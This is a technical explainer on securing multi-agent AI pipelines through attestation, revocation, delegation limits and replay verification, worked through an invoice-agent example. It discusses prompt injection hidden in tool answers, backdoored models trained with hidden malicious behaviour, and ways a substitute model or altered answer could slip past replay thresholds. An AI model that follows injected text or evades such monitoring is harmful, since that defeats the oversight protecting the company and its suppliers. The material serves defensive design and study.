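If the revocation service is unreachable, the company has to choose whether the gate should continue without a current list or stop. Continuing lets an attacker keep a revoked tool in use by blocking the service, while stopping means a short outage can halt every agent. The company can choose separately for each tool. The invoice agent might keep using the currency converter for a day, since the converter receives only amounts and currency codes, but stop using the bank-account checker after ten minutes.

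### Adding versions to a running container policy

Azure's confidential containers can accept a new container version without a new virtual machine by using signed policy fragments, which add rules while the machine is running. If the company wanted to update its currency converter this way, it would take these steps:

1. When it writes the original policy, the company names a signer, a feed (the place in a container registry where the fragments are kept), a minimum version number and the kinds of rule that a fragment may add. The hardware report covers this policy.
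2. When the new converter is ready, the company describes its container in a fragment, gives the fragment a version number and signs it.
3. The host passes the fragment to the virtual machine. Microsoft's *package ctrdtaskapi* (2023) defines a field for this in an update request, which contains the fragment as a signed document.
4. The guest agent checks the fragment against the conditions in the original policy. If they match, it permits the new container.

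In the sample policy on pkg.go.dev, a fragment from one named signer may add containers if the fragment's version number is at least 1. The data service doesn't need a new reference value, because the hash of the original policy stays the same. But the inductive argument for Parma then also depends on everything the signer approves in the future.

Fragments make it much easier to add versions than to withdraw them. Microsoft's *az confcom*, the reference for the tool that creates these policies, says that a fragment's version number should only increase. The minimum version number is part of the original policy, so raising it requires a new virtual machine and a new reference value. The tool has commands to create a fragment, attach it to an image and upload it, but none to withdraw it.

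Until the company raises the minimum, a dishonest host can choose an old fragment over a newer one if the old fragment's number meets the current minimum. A company that wants to approve every container itself should also check the default settings, because the tool adds fragments for containers that Azure uses for common features, such as mounting files and secrets, unless the user excludes them.

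If the registry is unreachable, the running machine can't get new fragments, but it keeps those it has already loaded and its existing containers continue to run. The data service can still respond to a withdrawal by rejecting the old policy hash. It then stops releasing invoices to the machine, but the machine keeps those it already has.

### Withdrawing a tool during a run

Suppose the company withdraws version 3 of the bank-account checker at 09:20, when the invoice agent has made nine of its 12 calls. The sixth and eighth went to the faulty version. The gate should immediately refuse new calls to that version and delete any stored results or leases for it. If a lookup is already in progress, the agent can abandon it and ignore the answer. Interrupting a payment could leave it half finished, so it is safer to let it finish and then check what happened.

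The agent also has to deal with the two answers it has already received, which are now in the text that the model reads before each decision. Telling the model to ignore them isn't reliable, particularly if a malicious tool hid instructions in its answer. It is better for the agent program to save the conversation before each call. It can then restore the conversation from just before the sixth call and continue with an accepted version of the tool. The seventh and ninth calls went to good tools, but the model chose them after reading a faulty answer, so the agent should reconsider them too.

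This recovery can conflict with the selection policy. The example policy for the invoice run permits two account checks, and the agent has used both. The gate would block the replacement checks unless the policy lets it exclude calls to a withdrawn version from the count. That exception should depend on the signed withdrawal, not on a request from the model, because hidden text could otherwise cause the model to request more checks.

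The right response also depends on the reason for the withdrawal. If the tool gave wrong answers, repeating the checks may be enough. If it copied account numbers to an outsider, repeating the checks won't help, and the company has to warn the affected suppliers. If researchers have found a flaw but there is no sign that anyone exploited it, the company might accept the existing answers and change the version only for later calls. The signed withdrawal could include a reason code so that the gate can apply the right rule without waiting for a person.

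If no accepted version is available, the agent should save its work, hold the payments that depend on the missing checks and report which invoices are incomplete. The other invoices can go ahead if the run's record shows that none of their results depended on the faulty tool.

### Renewal in the Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which OPAQUE released as a developer preview in September 2026, applies a renewal rule to models. A model's builder may want customers to run the model on their own servers without being able to copy its weights. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), WCM keeps the weights encrypted until a server proves that it meets the builder's conditions, and the builder's side can end access later.

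The manifest identifies the weights and lists acceptable measurements of the program that serves the model. The builder and a custodian, who runs the service that releases the model's key, both sign the policy. When the serving program starts, it sends the custodian's service fresh evidence. The service checks the evidence, including whether anyone has revoked it, and encrypts the key so that only that copy of the program can read it.

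In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE executive Siddique explains that the serving program must renew its authorisation within a set period or stop answering requests and wipe the key. For example, if the period is one hour and the service checks the current conditions at each renewal, the model can run for at most an hour after a withdrawal, plus the time it takes to publish the withdrawal.

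The same rule applies if the key service is unreachable. If the service fails at 09:10 and the next renewal is due at 09:40, the invoice agent loses its model at 09:40, even though nobody has withdrawn anything. The agent program can save the conversation and wait, or switch to another model if its policy allows one. The builder can also stop the company's agent by refusing renewal. Siddique told Help Net Security that WCM "protects the model from the customer," so a company that adopts it should negotiate the renewal period and the grounds for refusing renewal.

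The public tests give limited evidence that this works in practice. In Siddique's demonstration, the service released a key for an approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement, but both the evidence and the key were artificial. The 91 published test cases also passed, but they use artificial processor certificates and don't verify GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors. That is a more realistic test, but the company is reporting on its own product.

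Siddique also acknowledges that a change of status in the Python code doesn't prove that a production server has erased the key from memory. Developers have to connect the rule to the program that serves the model and give it a suitable clock. They also have to review that program for ways to export the weights, because wiping the key doesn't affect a decrypted copy that has already left the server.

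## Sub-agents that choose components of their own

The company's lists and withdrawals apply only to calls that go through its own gate. Suppose the tax sub-agent runs in a TEE on another machine and sends the invoice agent evidence of its program and its selection policy. The invoice agent accepts both measurements and hands over the unusual item. The sub-agent then picks a tool that searches tax rulings and starts another agent to translate one of them, but the invoice agent never sees either choice.

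Someone can attest the translator when it starts, but the translator may then start agents of its own. The data service had the same problem at 09:00, and here it arises with a sub-agent.

### Checking 14 sub-agents directly or through their parents

Suppose the invoice agent starts two sub-agents, each of those starts two more, and each of those starts another two, for a total of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sub-agents. The company, as the user, could check a report from each one. Or each parent could check its own two children and vouch for them, so that the company checks only the invoice agent.

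With **direct checking**, the company has to trust the hardware makers, its own verifier and its own reference values, but not any agent's judgement of another agent's evidence. It needs reference values for 14 programs, some of which may belong to firms it has never dealt with. It also relies on the parents to report their children. If a sub-agent started a third child without reporting it, the company would receive 14 valid reports and wouldn't know that a fifteenth agent existed.

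**Parent checking.** Seven agents have children, and each checks two reports. The total is still 14 checks, but no agent does more than two. Each parent acts as a delegated verifier, so the company has to trust its checking code and its list of acceptable measurements. The company also has to trust that each parent accepts only children that check their own children in the same way. A fault near the top therefore does more damage:

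| Agent with faulty checks | Sub-agents the company can no longer rely on |
|---|---|
| The invoice agent | 14 |
| A first-level sub-agent | 6 |
| A second-level sub-agent | 2 |

With five levels instead of three, a company checking directly would have to check 62 sub-agent reports, while each parent would still check two. Parent checking can also be faster because parents on the same level can work at the same time. If one check took 8.3 seconds, as it does for Omega's platform, parents would finish three levels in about 50 seconds, while the company would need about 116 seconds to check all 14 reports one after another.

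As a compromise, parents can check during the run and forward the reports for the company to audit later. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff for proofs about data. Checking a proof at every handover adds delay but leaves a detailed record. A single combined proof at the boundary between organisations needs only one verification but gives auditors less detail.

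Both designs need a reliable record of which agent started which. If only the child signs that record, someone who steals the child's key can name the invoice agent as the child's parent. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that the parent and child both sign, so the thief would also need the invoice agent's key. This doesn't help if both agents omit the record.

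### Why trust does not pass along the chain

If agent A has checked agent B, and B has checked agent C, A can't necessarily trust C. Forough and colleagues explain in their survey that whether A can trust C depends on what the claims mean, how the agents delegate work, and whether B has the authority to attest C on A's behalf. They write that no current TEE architecture natively supports this kind of transitive attestation.

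The meaning of the claims matters because a sub-agent may apply a weaker test than the agent that chose it would. Suppose the invoice agent accepts only programs that the company has reviewed, while its tax sub-agent accepts any program with a valid publisher's signature. The company has reviewed the tax sub-agent, but the tax sub-agent can then choose a signed translator that nobody at the company has reviewed.

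Delays also add up along the chain. If each agent fetches withdrawals from its parent once an hour, an agent three levels down could be three hours behind the company. Forough and colleagues found no complete method that covers integrity, freshness, revocation and the limits of delegation along a whole chain.

The agents can also lose track of what the user authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. A parent agent summarises the task, and its sub-agent receives only part of it, then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the program but not the user. An agent that only has to summarise a document might inherit permission to change it. Attestation wouldn't reveal this, because the agent would be running the right program. The review reports that several early proposals narrow permissions at each step and tie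 them to a task, but warns against treating this as a settled consensus.

*NostrAgent* (2026) takes a looser approach, in which agents vouch for each other with a confidence between 0 and 1. For a single path, the trust score is

0.5^(number of steps) × product of the confidences.

Even if every agent is fully confident, a three-step path scores 0.125. Two separate three-step paths raise the score to about 0.23, because the formula treats them as independent evidence. If both paths depend on the same mistaken source, the increase is misleading. By default, the calculation ignores paths longer than four steps. A score like this could help an agent choose between unfamiliar agents, but it doesn't show what program they are running.

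### Agents that nobody checks again

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system for agents that work across organisations. Each organisation certifies its own agents. Before an agent acts, the system checks the agent's model, a hash of its instructions and a selected tool against the approved versions.

The paper's simulation of eight organisations runs this check once, when a request first enters the federation. The paper acknowledges that agents the request reaches later, in another office or organisation, "are not checked again." When a request moves between organisations, the only entry check is whether the partner has been revoked. The paper says a real deployment would send the certificate and signature with every hop and attest the receiving agent at each one.

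The check stopped every attempt to replace an agent's model, and none were stopped when it was off. But those requests apparently went straight to the altered agent, where the check runs, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the tax sub-agent were genuine but the translator ran an altered model.

ATI checks every database call against its policy, including calls by agents further along. When one organisation told another to change its own records, the policy raised the share of attacks stopped from 16% to 71%. The remaining failures occur partly because the rule applies only when the agent calls the function that writes to the database.

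The machine that runs the agent produces the measurements without hardware attestation, so a compromised host could report the approved values. The attestation check took 0.2 microseconds because it compares values in the same process, so that figure is a poor guide to how much time hardware evidence would add at every hop.

### Zhou's delegation rule

Zhou limits what a parent can pass on, whichever sub-agent it picks. Each agent's certificate sets four limits, and a child's certificate is valid only if

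- its access tier is no more sensitive than the parent's,
- its permitted models are a subset of the parent's,
- its maximum request rate is no higher than the parent's, and
- its remaining delegation depth is strictly lower than the parent's.

The tiers run from T0, the most sensitive, to T3. A parent limited to T2 can therefore give a child T2 or T3, but not T1. The table applies the rule to the tax sub-agent, and any one of the refused values would invalidate its certificate:

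| Limit | Invoice agent | Allowed for the tax sub-agent | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access tier | T2 | T3 | T1 |
| Models | A and B | A | A and C |
| Requests per minute | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Remaining depth | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Because the depth must fall each time, a chain that starts at 3 ends after three levels of sub-agents. A compromised agent can't raise its own limits, because its parent signed them. In Zhou's measurements, verifying a chain of five certificates took about 164 microseconds.

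The depth limit doesn't restrict how many children each agent has, so three levels with 100 children per parent would allow more than a million sub-agents. Rate limits on individual agents don't cap their combined rate either. If all 14 sub-agents in the earlier example had the invoice agent's limit of 60 requests a minute, together they could send 840 a minute.

The rule also doesn't compare tool lists. Each certificate contains the manifest hash for its own agent, so the tax sub-agent could have an email tool that the invoice agent lacks, as long as the sub-agent's certificate met the four limits. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a child's capabilities must be a subset of its parent's. The child's certificate also can't outlast the parent's.

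Someone may revoke a parent agent after a child's narrow certificate is signed. The verifier in *AgentCap* (2026) therefore checks every signature and revocation from the last agent back to the root each time, without relying on stored results. It compares each child's limits with a copy of the parent's limits taken at delegation. If the company later tightened the invoice agent's limits, it would probably also have to revoke the tax sub-agent's token for the change to apply there.

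### When one policy is no broader than another

Zhou's four limits are easy to compare because they are numbers, ranks and lists. A selection policy can contain much more complicated rules. The child's policy is no broader than the parent's if

every call that the child's policy permits is also a call that the parent's policy permits.

Software can check that a sub-agent's tool list stays within its parent's by looking up each of the sub-agent's tools in the parent's list. It can also check some argument patterns. For example, the invoice policy accepts account numbers of 15 to 34 capital letters and digits. If the sub-agent's policy accepts only "CH" followed by 19 digits, it is narrower, because every number it permits has 21 characters, all of them capital letters or digits.

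Call limits are harder because they depend on earlier calls. The invoice policy permits two account checks. If both sub-agents get the same limit, neither has a broader policy than its parent, but the three agents together can make six checks. To keep the total at two, the agents need a shared counter, or the parent has to give up one of its own checks for each one it grants to a sub-agent.

When rules read outside data, comparing the text of the two policies can't guarantee that the child's policy will stay within the parent's limits. Suppose the parent's policy permits payments to suppliers on one list, and the child's policy uses another. Even if every supplier on the child's list is on the parent's today, someone could later add one that isn't.

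If policies are arbitrary programs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a child's policy is broader than its parent's. Rego, which Parma and Omega use, is more restricted, but its rules can still combine many built-in functions with outside data. Cedar has no loops or regular expressions, which makes automatic comparison more practical. With either language, testing sample calls can prove that a child's policy is broader by finding a call that only the child's policy permits, but it can't prove that no such call exists.

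The company can avoid comparing the two policies by requiring every call to satisfy both, as with a fixed policy and one that a model writes. This works only if every call by the sub-agent passes through a gate that applies both policies. If another firm runs the tax sub-agent, the company needs evidence that the firm uses such a gate.

The data service can also set the limit itself. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), the owner of the data decides which fields agents may use, for what purpose and over how many hops, without knowing which sub-agents will appear. A sub-agent presents a chain of signatures that identifies it but grants no permissions. The owner's side works out the permissions from the current agreement at each request. If the owner has ended the agreement, the sub-agent can't use an old chain of signatures to get data, provided the system checks for revocation. The owner can't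 recall invoices that the sub-agent already has.

### Replay checks along a chain

A narrow policy doesn't show that the tax sub-agent used the model it declared. When there is no hardware evidence, Zhou relies on replaying recorded inputs through the declared model to check this. The sender signs a hash of the input, so a dishonest agent can't invent an input that makes its answer look right.

Zhou's chain theorem concerns a person who starts a chain of n agents, each of which passes its output to the next. Let agent k be the first one that a verifier can't replay. Then:

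for every agent after k, a verifier can't trace its output back to a legitimate computation that began with the person.

This is true even if the later agents can be replayed perfectly. Suppose the invoice agent and the translator can be replayed, but the tax sub-agent between them can't. Replay can then confirm that the translator's model produced the translation, but not that the tax sub-agent's declared model produced the text being translated. A missing record leaves the same gap, because the verifier then has no signed input to replay.

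The theorem follows directly from its assumptions, and it doesn't show that the later answers are wrong. Attesting the tax sub-agent in hardware, or having a person review its output, would repair the chain at that point. It is harder to judge how well the assumptions fit real agents.

Sub-agents usually send their answers back, so an unverifiable answer can affect the agents above it. The invoice agent, for example, may use the tax sub-agent's answer to decide which tool to call next. Zhou's advice to place models that are hard to replay at the ends of the tree, where no agent comes after them, assumes that work moves in only one direction.

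Replay must also distinguish the declared model from a substitute. For prose, Zhou accepts an answer if at least 10% of its characters match the replay. Models from different providers averaged an 11.4% match, so a typical substitute would pass. That average is above the threshold, although Zhou describes it as well below.

A threshold of 14.6% separated the models best. Even at that threshold, the share of substitutes accepted and the share of genuine answers rejected added up to about 43%. Zhou therefore combines four measures of similarity and flags an answer that fails any of them. This should catch more substitutes, but it also raises more false alarms.

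Replay did much better against models with hidden malicious behaviour. Zhou trained such behaviour into three small open-weight models, and replay detected at least 90% of the altered models in every configuration. The training had changed the models' ordinary answers so much that, on average, only 5.7% of characters matched the original answers. Zhou leaves open whether a more careful attacker could change them less.

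The last assumption is that a sample of replays represents the agent's real work. If n randomly chosen replays all pass, then with 99% confidence the share of inputs on which the model would fail is at most

1 − 0.01^(1/n).

With 200 replays, this limit is about 2.3%, so a substitute that misbehaved only on one supplier's invoices, say one invoice in 1,000, could easily go undetected. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 4,600 replays. Replay is also a poor defence against prompt injection, because the genuine model may well follow the same hidden text again.

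### Tests with 5 to 20 agents

Versions of Zhou's paper differ in the overhead and number of attacks they report. The figures here come from the version that reports seven end-to-end attacks and overhead below 0.02%. The paper's main test used a coordinator and four specialist agents for research, analysis, writing and review. Each run made seven checked calls and took about 60 seconds with a live model. The checks took about 10 milliseconds of that, mostly to write signed records.

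Zhou then increased the number of agents:

| Agents | Records written | Time spent on checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 6.9 milliseconds |
| 10 | 16 | 12.9 milliseconds |
| 20 | 33 | 30.0 milliseconds |

The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of records. But these runs used simulated tool delays, so the 0.02% figure was measured only for five agents, although the abstract gives it for pipelines of 5 to 20 agents with live models.

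The system detected all seven attacks, while ordinary login credentials and standard activity logs detected none. Two of the attacks targeted delegation. In one, a sub-agent had no valid certificate chain, and in the other, an agent delegated beyond its permitted depth. The system detected one of the seven attacks by replay after the run had finished, although the abstract describes all seven detections as real-time.

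That replay was an easy case, because the attacker's answer had no characters in common with the genuine one. The threshold was an 85% match, and an attacker who changed only one account number in a long, otherwise genuine answer would probably score well above it.

The five agents also had fixed roles, and the system used signed certificates without hardware evidence. The tests therefore did not measure how long a sub-agent takes to find an unfamiliar agent in a registry and attest it before giving it work.
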